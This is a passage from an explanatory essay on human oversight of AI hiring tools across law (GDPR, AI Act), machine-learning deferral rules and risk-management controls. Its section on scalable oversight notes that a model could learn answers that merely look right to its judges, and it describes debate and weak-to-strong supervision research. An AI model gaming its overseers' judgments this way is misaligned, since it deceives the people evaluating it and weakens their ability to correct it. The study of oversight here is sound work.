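| Effect of human involvement | Enough of it takes the decision outside the rule | It helps to fulfil a duty, and the system stays high-risk |
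| Most useful evidence | What a person did in each case | What the system enables overseers to do, and whether they can do it |

Under the AI Act, a person's sign-off exempts nobody, and a lawyer still has to ask whether the vendor designed the tool so that the person signing could spot a bad score. A lawyer who learned about human involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR may overlook this question and treat the problem as solved once they find where a person signs off.

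The opposite mistake is to assume that good oversight under Article 14 also satisfies data protection law. Putting recruiters on the loop, for example, might be proportionate oversight under the AI Act, but if the tool sends rejections that no recruiter has read, each rejection is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Both mistakes are predictions from the wording of the two laws, not observations of lawyers at work.

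### A checklist with 488 questions

Lawyers often interpret a broad standard by breaking it into questions that others can answer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, did this for recruitment tools built on another company's large language model. University researchers worked with a bank's compliance and development teams to turn the AI Act's main requirements for providers into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, about 40 of which concern Article 14. Developers answer with evidence, and the compliance assessment must show that they have satisfied every item.

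Three of the oversight questions show how much the evidence has to vary:

- "Who is responsible for human oversight" needs only a document, such as a role description with a name attached.
- "How are override or reversal actions logged and traced?" needs a technical specification, and a cautious lawyer would also ask for a sample entry to confirm that the log works.
- "Is the user interface designed to support effective oversight and reduce automation bias?" needs a test. A design document can show what the product team intended, but only a trial with recruiters can show whether they notice faulty scores.

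The checklist doesn't sort its questions in this way, and some of the evidence it suggests is too weak to answer them. For example, one question is what information and tools help overseers interpret the output properly. The suggested evidence is the output of an explanation technique, which would prove that the tool produces explanations but not that recruiters understand them. The objection that Langer, Lazar and Baum raise to checklists therefore applies to this one too. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies in real workplaces and the involvement of affected people to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the checklist improves a system.

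It prompts decisions that a project might otherwise postpone. One question is what happens to cases already processed when a malfunction halts the system. Someone has to decide how the employer will treat applicants who already have scores before the lawyer can document that policy.

### What a contract can allocate

The vendor and the employer each have duties under the AI Act, and their contract can settle much of the detail. Hennis says a customer can leave technical documentation, logging, accuracy testing, retraining and notice of incidents to a supplier. It can't contract out meaningful human involvement to another company, he argues, because the GDPR duty stays with the controller. That is slightly too strong, since an employer could presumably pay an agency to read applications. But the employer would still be responsible for whether the agency's staff had read them and could change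 the result.

The employer's lawyer should therefore use the contract to obtain what the recruiters need for a real review, including the reasons for each score, a setting that holds back rejections until a recruiter has acted, and a log the employer can export. The lawyer might also ask for notice of model updates and permission to test the tool with deliberately faulty scores.

The vendor may be unable to promise all of this. Punzi and colleagues explain that if its tool runs on another company's language model, the AI Act entitles it only to fairly general documentation about that model. The Act calls for written agreements between the companies to cover the missing information, and encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms, but the office had not published any when the paper was written. A vendor with little bargaining power may then have to promise customers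 explanations of its tool's scores without knowing enough about the model to explain them fully.

Instructions for use can also shift work to the employer, which must follow them under Article 26. The checklist asks whether the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer are "appropriate and feasible". Suppose the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to read every application that the tool would reject. Reading 4,000 applications a month carefully, at ten minutes each, takes about 667 hours, but the recruiters have only 360. If both sides sign anyway, the vendor can document that it identified an oversight measure, while the employer breaches the instructions from the first month.

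### The file on 4,000 rejections

The employer's lawyer first has to decide which outcomes count as decisions. The UK's ICO defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after some evaluation, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Its guidance doesn't bind an employer in the EU, but the definition is usable. Applicants can lose their chance of a job in several ways, and whether each counts as a decision is clearer in some cases than in others.

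- The tool rejects an application below the threshold and sends the email. This is almost certainly a solely automated decision. The employer could argue that a person chose the threshold, and the ICO does accept that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop takes. But the score comes from evaluating the applicant, so the argument is weak. It would be stronger for a rule that rejects anyone without a required licence.
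- A recruiter confirms a list of rejections without opening the applications. A person took part, but not in a way that meets the ICO's criteria, because the recruiter never considered the facts behind each score.
- An application passes the threshold but ranks so low that nobody opens it before the employer fills the job. Nobody formally rejected it, though the ranking determined the result. Lawyers could disagree about this one, and a cautious lawyer would treat it as a decision.

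With 360 hours, the recruiters can carefully read 2,160 of the 4,000 applications below the threshold. For the other 1,840, the employer can pay for about 307 more hours of reading, or accept that the decisions are automated and look for an exception. Consent is unlikely to work, because applicants who fear being rejected can hardly refuse freely. The employer might instead argue that, with 10,000 applications a month, it needs automation to enter into contracts with the people it hires. The obvious reply is that two full-time employees could do roughly 307 hours of reading a month, so automation would be cheaper but not necessary. The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would have helped the employer on this point.

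The lawyer then has to establish who can reverse a rejection. Recruiters' job descriptions should let them move an applicant forward without a manager's permission, and their software accounts must allow it too. Managers also have to tolerate it in practice, and some in Poland's employment services did not. For applicants who contest an automated rejection, it would be sensible to name someone who didn't make or confirm the first decision.

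Under the GDPR, the employer, as controller, must be able to demonstrate compliance, so it needs a record of each review. A useful record would contain the score and reasons shown to the recruiter, the recruiter's name, when they opened the application and when they decided, the outcome with a short explanation, and when the rejection email went out. The order of these times matters most, because a review after the email can't have influenced the rejection.

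Such a record can also count against the employer. If it shows a recruiter confirming 300 rejections in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, it is good evidence that the involvement was a formality. With a less detailed log, the employer would avoid creating that evidence but couldn't prove the genuine reviews either. Even a full log shows only how long an application stayed open, not whether anyone read it. The lawyer has to specify the log before the vendor delivers the tool, because nobody can reconstruct review times the software never stored.

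## How do machine-learning engineers build human oversight into a system?

The lawyer's log of review times is fairly easy for an engineer to build, because the lawyer can list what it must record and when. "Effective oversight" is harder to build, because someone must first define it as behaviour that a test can check.

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that decides what a system must do. Its international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, calls for requirements to be complete, consistent, feasible, traceable and verifiable, among other qualities. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that human oversight lags behind safety, security and privacy, for which engineers already have recognised types of requirement and methods for deriving them.

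A requirement such as "Recruiters must oversee the tool effectively" has to be made more specific before anyone can verify it. One verifiable version is "The tool must not send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application and confirmed the result", because a tester can try to send a rejection without opening the file. But this version is much narrower, and a recruiter can satisfy it by opening each file for two seconds before confirming the result.

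### Technical counterparts to Article 14(4)

Engineers tend to implement oversight as a log, an explanation output, a routing rule, a permission limit or a stop function. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure, but it gives engineers more freedom over the other features. Most of these features fit reasonably well with one of the five abilities that Article 14(4) lists for human overseers.

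| Ability of the overseer | Technical counterpart | What a test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Log, with alerts for unusual patterns | The log records every score, and an alert appears when the scores shift |
| Remain aware of automation bias | None that is obvious | Whether a warning appears, but not whether anyone is aware of the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanation output | Each score comes with reasons, and changing those parts of the application changes the score |
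| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Routing rule, permission limit | Uncertain cases reach a recruiter, and no rejection goes out without confirmation |
| Intervene or stop the system | Stop function | Scoring halts, and unsent rejections stay unsent |

The routing rule matches Article 14 least closely. The article lets a person choose whether to rely on an output "in any particular situation", but under a routing rule the model's own probabilities determine which situations a person sees.

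Engineers at the travel technology company Amadeus have taken this kind of translation further. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, sort failures of oversight into five types that software can look for:

- the planned oversight measures are missing or only partly in place;
- no interface lets the overseer understand the system and intervene;
- the overseer can't disregard, override and reverse an output, each as a separate action, in the time available;
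- the system sends no automatic notifications;
- the overseer lacks information about the system's abilities, its limits and how to read its output.

Their logging checks are more exact. Each log entry must include the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flag. In the test, their program found every breach of the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, since it only had to compare two numbers. Across all types of gap, including accuracy and robustness, it scored 0.831 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed gaps and false alarms. The best alternative scored 0.533. The test covered only 41 questionnaire answers about nine systems. The program also checks only what an organisation writes about its system, so a false but confident answer could pass.

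None of the five types covers awareness of automation bias, the one ability without an obvious technical counterpart. Laux and Ruschemeier describe awareness as a subjective internal state, and add that a single decision will rarely show that the bias was at work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, proposes a counterpart, which is to label the agent's claims by the evidence for them and mark some as unverified. Such a label might well prompt a user to check a claim, but it describes the output, while the Act is concerned with the user's own tendency to rely on it. The handbook's other technical matches are more convincing, including a release gate, where a person decides whether the agent's work goes ahead, and a key that interrupts the agent.

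Engineers can supply evidence about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for lapses of attention in the timestamps of oversight decisions. Screen design matters too, but that is mainly the product team's work.

### Chow's rule

Deferral, in which a model passes a case to a human instead of deciding it, has the most developed mathematics of any form of oversight. It dates to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) cites a 1970 paper by Chow for the rule that engineers still use.

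A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, the highest of which is *p*. If the model decides the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a human review costs *c*, and, for now, the human is always right. The expected cost is then 1 − *p* if the model decides and *c* if a human does. Review therefore costs less when *p* is below 1 − *c*, and the system should send those cases to a human.

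Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, so *c* = 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. If the recruitment tool gives "unsuitable" a probability of 0.85, an automatic rejection has an expected cost of 0.15, so the application should go to a recruiter at a cost of 0.1. At 0.95, the expected cost of an automatic rejection is only 0.05, so the tool should reject the application. The engineer doesn't need exact probabilities for most cases, because it only matters whether they are above or below the threshold.

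Recruiters also make mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as a special case of deferral in which the second decision-maker predicts perfectly. If the recruiter has an error rate of *h*, the expected loss from a review rises to *c* + *h*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *c* − *h*. With *c* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85, so the tool now decides an application with a top probability of 0.87 instead of sending it to a recruiter.

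If recruiters get 40% of cases wrong, the threshold falls to 0.5. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the likelier one can't be below 0.5, so the tool never sends an application to a recruiter. That may be the cheapest arrangement, but it removes human review because the recruiters are bad at it. Under Article 26, the employer would have to give them better training and support.

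Someone also has to set the costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of review varies from case to case, which would suit an employer whose applications vary in length. The basic rule counts every wrong decision as 1, so rejecting a good applicant counts the same as interviewing a weak one. An engineer could weight the two errors differently, but would then have to decide whether to include the applicant's loss as well as the employer's.

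### What the engineer has to know

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated and the engineer knows the human error rate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines calibration as predictions with confidence *p* being correct with probability *p*. If the tool is right only 80% of the time when its top probability is 0.95, those automatic decisions are wrong 20% of the time, not 5%, and the rule withholds applications that recruiters should see.

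Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) that calibration also depends on which cases the engineer groups together. Suppose the tool's top probability is 0.9 for each of 1,000 applications, and it is right about 900 of them. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole group. But if 100 of the applicants are career changers, the tool could be right about only 60 of them and about 840 of the other 900. With a threshold of 0.85, no recruiter sees any of the 1,000 applications, and about 40 career changers get a wrong decision.

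The human error rate also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If an engineer assumes *h* = 0.05 when it is really 0.15, the threshold will be 0.85 instead of 0.75, and tired reviewers will get cases that the model would have decided at lower cost.

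In recruitment, *h* is hard to know because the employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. An engineer might therefore treat past recruiters' decisions as the correct answers. But then those recruiters have an error rate of zero by definition, and a probability of 0.9 means only that a recruiter would probably have agreed.

The human may also know something that the system can't observe. For example, a recruiter might recognise that a gap in a CV began when a local factory closed. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a routing rule without such information generally can't divide the work in the best possible way, because it can only use the human's average reliability on cases that look alike to the system. They add that a rule detailed enough to account for everything the human knows might make the human unnecessary.

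### Learning when to defer

Engineers can also train a model to defer instead of setting the threshold by hand. The usual method, called learning to defer, uses training data that contain the correct answer and a human's answer for each case. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer, and raises "defer" whenever the human was right. In use, the model passes a case to a human if "defer" is at least as high as every other output. Ideally, the model defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. This is the earlier rule with *c* set to zero and a separate *h* for each case.

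Most systems that learn when to defer to a human treat the human's reliability as fixed over time. Mou and colleagues built one that also takes into account whether the human was right on recent deferred cases. They first tested it on image classification, with simulated humans whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, the new system raised average accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but there were only 200 answers from each annotator, so the smallest gain could have been chance.

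The new system also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the humans were again simulated. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues also exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. They say the system must be tested with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use.

Most of the gain in the image test came from the pattern over time that the system had learned in training. Without feedback on the human's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points. An employer might therefore get much of the benefit by learning when its recruiters usually tire, if the pattern is stable.

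When the human tires, the system decides more cases itself. A manager with the same accuracy data could instead give the recruiter a break. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that letting the system decide more cases can reduce oversight if the model is also wrong, and that an employer could use the accuracy records to monitor workers. The system may also miss a person's recovery, because it measures their accuracy only on the cases it defers to them.

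Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* lists methods for choosing among several experts, for training with few human answers, and for adapting to experts who weren't in the training data.

### The 8,500 applications that nobody reads

Chow's rule sets no limit on the number of reviews, but the hypothetical employer's recruiters have only 360 hours a month. The engineer could rank the 10,000 applications by top probability and send the least certain 15% to a recruiter. The recruiters would then have 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,500 reviews, more than the ten minutes a careful reading takes.

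Choosing 15% also implies a ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of a wrong decision, even if nobody intended it to. If the resulting cut-off is a top probability of 0.8, the employer is acting as if a review, including the risk of human error, costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

Recruiters don't read the other 8,500 applications. If the tool is well calibrated and its average top probability for these applications is 0.95, it will get about 425 of them wrong. Recruiters won't see these errors, because the rule selects only applications where the model's confidence is low. If a fault made the tool overconfident about a whole group of applicants, the rule would keep that group's applications from the recruiters who are meant to notice such faults.

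Human involvement in the 1,500 reviews doesn't establish that anyone oversees the tool. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a system can have a human in the loop and still lack human oversight in the sense of Article 14, which also requires preparation, a real ability to intervene and a role in reducing risk. Under the routing rule, recruiters decide the applications they receive but don't have to check how the tool handles the rest.

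The data protection problem also remains. Even if all 1,500 reviews went to the 4,000 applications the tool would reject, at least 2,500 rejections would almost certainly still be solely automated.

Recruiters could partly fix this by reading the 1,500 uncertain applications for ten minutes each, which takes 250 hours, and spending the other 110 hours on 660 applications chosen at random from the 8,500. The random sample would show roughly how often the tool is confidently wrong, at least by the recruiters' standard. It wouldn't help most of the applicants the tool misjudged, and it wouldn't make the unread rejections lawful.

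### From gaps in responsibility to requirements

Mao and colleagues propose a method for software that uses generative AI. They start with the people who have to answer for a system's results and look for responsibility gaps, in which nobody can properly be held to account because responsibility doesn't match actual control. Their worked example is an AI assistant that reviews contracts at a law firm.

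1. **Describe the system.** The analyst rates how often people can intervene and how far they can see the system's reasoning. The contract assistant is low on both, a pattern that Mao and colleagues call "autonomous generation". The analyst can add other factors, here the high legal and financial stakes.
2. **Describe the human roles.** Each role combines a level of authority with a way of interacting with the system. The paralegal who approves or changes the suggestions is a "reviewer", and the senior lawyer who watches over the process is a "coordinator". The other common roles are operator, maintainer and auditor.
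3. **Pair the system with each role to find the gaps.** The paralegal is responsible for approving revisions but can't trace the evidence behind them, which is an accountability gap. The senior lawyer supervises a process without seeing how the assistant reaches its results, so it is unclear who owns those results.
4. **Derive the requirements.** The analyst sets a goal, assigns it to a person or to the system, asks what could prevent it, and writes a requirement to remove each obstacle. The assistant must show its sources, a confidence indicator and a short summary of its reasoning, and keep detailed logs. The paralegal must check the evidence before approving a change, and the senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

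Engineers could use the same steps for the recruitment tool. The recruiters would be reviewers for the 1,500 applications they receive, but the 8,500 that the tool rejects would have no reviewer. If the HR manager is only a coordinator, nobody is clearly responsible for rejecting an application that no one has read. One possible requirement is that the tool holds every rejection for a named reviewer. Another is that the HR manager examines a random sample each month and has the authority to stop the tool.

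The method makes it easy to trace a requirement back to the problem behind it, but it doesn't make the requirement testable. The paralegal in the example must find "adequate" evidence. Because the example doesn't define "adequate", an engineer would still need a number or a procedure to test the requirement.

Mao and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary goal-based one in a study of 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each person analysed two clinical documentation systems, one with each method. Two independent experts gave the new method's results higher average scores on six of seven quality measures. Participants also generally favoured the new method, but the questionnaire asked whether they agreed that it was better, which may have encouraged agreement. The published procedure also put the ordinary method first, so practice could explain part of the improvement.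 Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the method in industrial projects.

### "Scalable oversight" at AI laboratories

At AI laboratories, "oversight" often refers instead to the problem of training a system when it is impractical to check its work often. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a lost phone. People could tell the robot's designers if they were missing something, but the designers couldn't ask them about every object.

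The emphasis has since moved from work that is expensive to check to work that people can't easily judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Human judgments are an important training signal for current models, so a model could learn to produce answers that merely look right to the people judging them.

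One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several AI judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The human judges chose the true statement of a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse. The result is encouraging for human judges, but their accuracy after a debate was still only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

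The overseer in this research needn't be human. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak model stands in for people and supervises a stronger one. The score runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than the weak one, to 1, if it reaches its full ability. An experiment like this can inform the training of future models, but it couldn't show that an employer has complied with Article 14, which concerns people overseeing a system in use. An engineer at an AI laboratory and a company lawyer could therefore agree that a project needs "better oversight" but have different work in mind.

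The laboratory research may still help the recruitment project. A recruiter who sees only the tool's reasons for rejecting someone is much like a judge with a single AI adviser. An engineer could instead have the tool give the best case for and against each applicant whose suitability is uncertain. However, Carro and colleagues used statements known to be true or false, and an applicant's suitability is seldom that clear.

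## How do risk officers turn human oversight into controls?

In risk management, "oversight" often means that a board or an independent department supervises how the organisation handles its risks. A risk officer who asks who has oversight of the recruitment tool may therefore be thinking of a board committee whose members have never seen an application. In this sense of the word, a recruiter who checks the tool's scores is part of what the committee supervises.

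A single document can use "oversight" in both senses. Fintech News Singapore summarises draft guidelines on AI from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor. The draft makes boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk management, which includes setting policies and fostering a suitable risk culture. It later lists "human oversight" among the controls over a system's life cycle, alongside data management and testing. A bank could therefore truthfully report that it had strengthened oversight without changing anything for the staff who review the system's outputs.

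### Three lines and a board

Risk officers usually divide responsibility according to the three lines model. *The Three Lines in 2026*, an article by the risk software vendor Protecht, traces the model back to at least 2003, when the UK's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, popularised the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, it published another update in July 2026, mainly for boards, though Protecht finds the core of the model unchanged.

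- The first line consists of the managers who run an activity. They own its risks and operate its controls.
- The second line consists of specialists, such as risk and compliance officers, who support, monitor and challenge those managers.
- The third line is internal audit, which independently examines whether the arrangements work and reports to the board as well as to management.

The board decides how much risk to accept and supervises the rest of the organisation. In the 2020 version of its Three Lines Model, the IIA acknowledges that the board is logically a line too, but doesn't call it one, to avoid confusion.

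The head of recruitment can't pass the risk of wrongful rejections to the risk officer, because managers remain responsible for managing risk even where the law requires a separate risk department. The risk officer isn't fully independent of management, since the IIA treats monitoring and advice as part of management regardless of who the risk officer reports to. Only internal auditors have to stay out of management decisions, so an auditor who recently ran the recruiters' review procedure shouldn't audit it.

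In practice, the lines are harder to separate. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks argues that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that it is no longer clear who belongs to it. An information security team, for instance, operates controls and also advises others on theirs. An engineer who runs the recruitment tool and monitors its scores would have the same double role. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, acknowledges "tensions and cultural disconnects" between the lines. Auditors, risk officers and compliance staff don't coordinate much either. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 of them, in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature effort to integrate their work. Wolters Kluwer, the software company that ran the survey, sells products for integrating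 it.

Lawyers and auditors have also disagreed openly about what the board's oversight involves. Auditors want boards to ask for evidence. The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and general counsel, objected to parts of the IIA's draft in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026). Under the draft, boards would determine what level and combination of assurance and advice they needed. The Society thought this could suggest a more active role than boards usually take, and asked the IIA to make clear that the model creates no new obligations for them. Boards' lawyers worry that a conceptual model will become a benchmark for judging directors.

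### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models such as large language models, includes a similar division of roles. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's Commitment 8 covers who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

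The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 of the Code. Measure 8.1 requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and to describe the allocation in their safety and security frameworks. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires them to promote a healthy risk culture. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It starts by interpreting the text, a lawyer's task, and ends with a detailed checklist that a risk officer could use.

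The commitment doesn't bind the hypothetical employer, which only uses a recruitment tool, but its categories fit the project well. The match with the three lines in this table is inferred from the names and roles.

| Three lines model | Commitment 8 | Recruitment project |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Risk oversight | A board committee limits how many wrongful rejections are acceptable |
| First line | Risk ownership | The head of recruitment runs the reviews and answers for the results |
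| Second line | Risk support and monitoring | The risk officer checks the figures and challenges them |
| Third line | Risk assurance | An internal auditor tests whether the arrangement works |

The recruiters who read applications do not have their own row because they work under the head of recruitment, but Article 14 of the AI Act makes people in their position central to oversight.

Two general frameworks cover both the board and the reviewer. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority and to review how the management system performs. It also requires internal audits. Its guidance mentions human oversight as an area that may need a defined role, and suggests having reviewers with the authority to override the AI system. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency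 NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. It also calls for policies that distinguish the roles of people who use an AI system from those of people who oversee it, and for human oversight processes to be defined, assessed and documented. Neither framework sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch, so the organisation has to choose it.

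### How a recruiter becomes a control

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. A recruiter's review of an application fits this definition. A risk officer would typically handle this review in five steps.

1. **Enter the risk in a register**, a list of what could go wrong. The entry might be "The tool rejects suitable applicants", with an estimate of how often this would happen without any controls.
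2. **Describe the control precisely.** "Human review" is too vague to test. "A recruiter reads each application about which the tool is uncertain, and can change the result before any email goes out" is specific enough.
3. **Name an owner.** This would be the head of recruitment, who controls the recruiters' workload, and not the individual recruiter.
4. **Estimate the remaining risk.** The officer credits the control with some reduction, and the board decides whether it can accept what is left.
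5. **Test the control's design and operation.** NTMA's *Risk Management*, from the Irish state's debt and asset manager, gives this task to internal audit.

A test of design checks whether the control would reduce the risk if people carried it out as described. A procedure that requires recruiters to read all 4,000 provisional rejections carefully would fail because they don't have time. The engineer's plan to send them only the 1,500 least certain applications passes, at least in terms of the time required. A test of operation checks whether people carried out the control throughout the period. An auditor might pick 25 rejections from the reviewed group and check in the log that a recruiter opened each application before the email went out.

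A control can pass both tests even if no one has measured how many errors the recruiters catch. Suppose the tool would reject 200 suitable applicants a month without review. The risk officer assumes that recruiters catch 90% of these errors and records a remaining risk of 20 wrongful rejections a month.

That figure is wrong if only 80 of the 200 are among the 1,500 applications that recruiters see. At a detection rate of 90%, recruiters would catch 72, and 128 suitable applicants would still lose their chance. If the true detection rate is 40%, recruiters would catch 32, and the remaining risk would be 168, more than eight times the figure in the register, even though every entry in the log could be in order.

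The error can also affect decisions outside the register. The employer might see a remaining risk of 20 and use the tool for more jobs or drop another safeguard. In the UK, boards that follow the corporate governance code must make a public declaration about their risk management and internal controls for accounting periods that began on or after 1 January 2026. According to the Chartered IIA, the British and Irish auditors' body, boards need to decide how much to trust the work of the first and second lines. A guessed detection rate could end up supporting the board's declaration.

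Frameworks that match human involvement to risk can encourage risk officers to assume that adding a reviewer makes a system safer. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. This is a sensible way to allocate people's time, but it is based on the system's risk rather than the reviewer's ability. They recommend training reviewers, and also quote researcher Ben Green's 2022 conclusion that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If Green is right about a given workplace, assigning a reviewer there improves the risk rating without much changing the actual risk.

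The officer can replace the guess with a measurement by planting known errors. The vendor could put faulty scores on copies of 50 old applications, and the employer could mix them into the recruiters' queue without sending any emails. If recruiters corrected 20 of the 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 55%, a wide range that still rules out 90%.

### Effective challenge in banks

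Banks have the most developed practice of this kind, because they have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and estimate how much they might lose. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, that made "effective challenge" the guiding principle of model risk management. The term meant critical analysis by informed, objective people who could find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Under the guidance, this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

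Three US regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which it describes as the work of objective experts from a model's development through its monitoring. The experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

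By this description, a recruiter who overrules a score does a narrower job than a bank's challenger, who tries to correct the model rather than a single result. If the tool misjudges career changers, a recruiter can correct the scores only of those whose applications reach the queue. A challenger can ask why it happens and hold up the next release until the vendor fixes it. An organisation needs both, and a risk officer who finds only recruiters with override buttons could reasonably report that nobody is challenging the tool itself.

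The Federal Reserve's text also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. It says this comparison helps to evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on it. A bank could make the same comparison for staff who override credit decisions, but it would learn only whether the people it lent to repaid, not whether those it refused would have. The employer likewise can't learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

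The 2026 guidance has less force than the 2011 version it replaced. Examiners long treated the 2011 version as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The 2026 version sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also removed explicit expectations about the board's role, according to the consultancy Patomak in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

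OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It would not cover a bank's recruitment tool built on a large language model, for example. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. Until they issue further guidance, banks have to base their controls for them on their general risk management.

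The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer that borrows the banks' approach and records only its own losses in its risk register would give a low rating to the harm that the Act is meant to prevent. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant may cost the employer almost nothing if another good applicant takes the job.

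Singapore has taken a broader approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, though firms can adapt them to their own risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). They cover generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

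The provisions on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls a year later. If the final text keeps the draft's structure, boards will have to organise their supervision of AI risk a year before their institutions have to meet the expectations on human review. That order is defensible, since someone first has to decide which reviews matter, but it means a bank could have all its committees in place in 2027 and still not know how well its reviewers perform.

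### Sampling 300 of the unread applications

In the recruitment project, the risk officer's most urgent problem is the 8,500 applications that the tool decides without a recruiter. The officer could start by checking a random sample of 300, which would take less than half the time the engineer's plan leaves for random checks.

Suppose the tool is wrong about 1% of the 8,500. An application chosen at random then has a 99% chance of being correctly decided, and the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

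1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If it contains none, the officer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 85 wrong decisions a month.

The officer learns much less from finding one error. If the engineer's estimate of about 425 errors, or 5%, is right, the sample should contain around 15 and will almost certainly contain at least one, so the officer needs to count them all. Fifteen errors in 300 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, and the board committee would have to say in advance what rate is too high.

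The 95% also holds only if the readers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and restoring it to 95% takes a sample of about 600. Readers shouldn't see the tool's score beforehand, to avoid automation bias. Ideally, they also wouldn't be the recruiters whose work the officer is assessing, though a small employer may have nobody else who knows the jobs.

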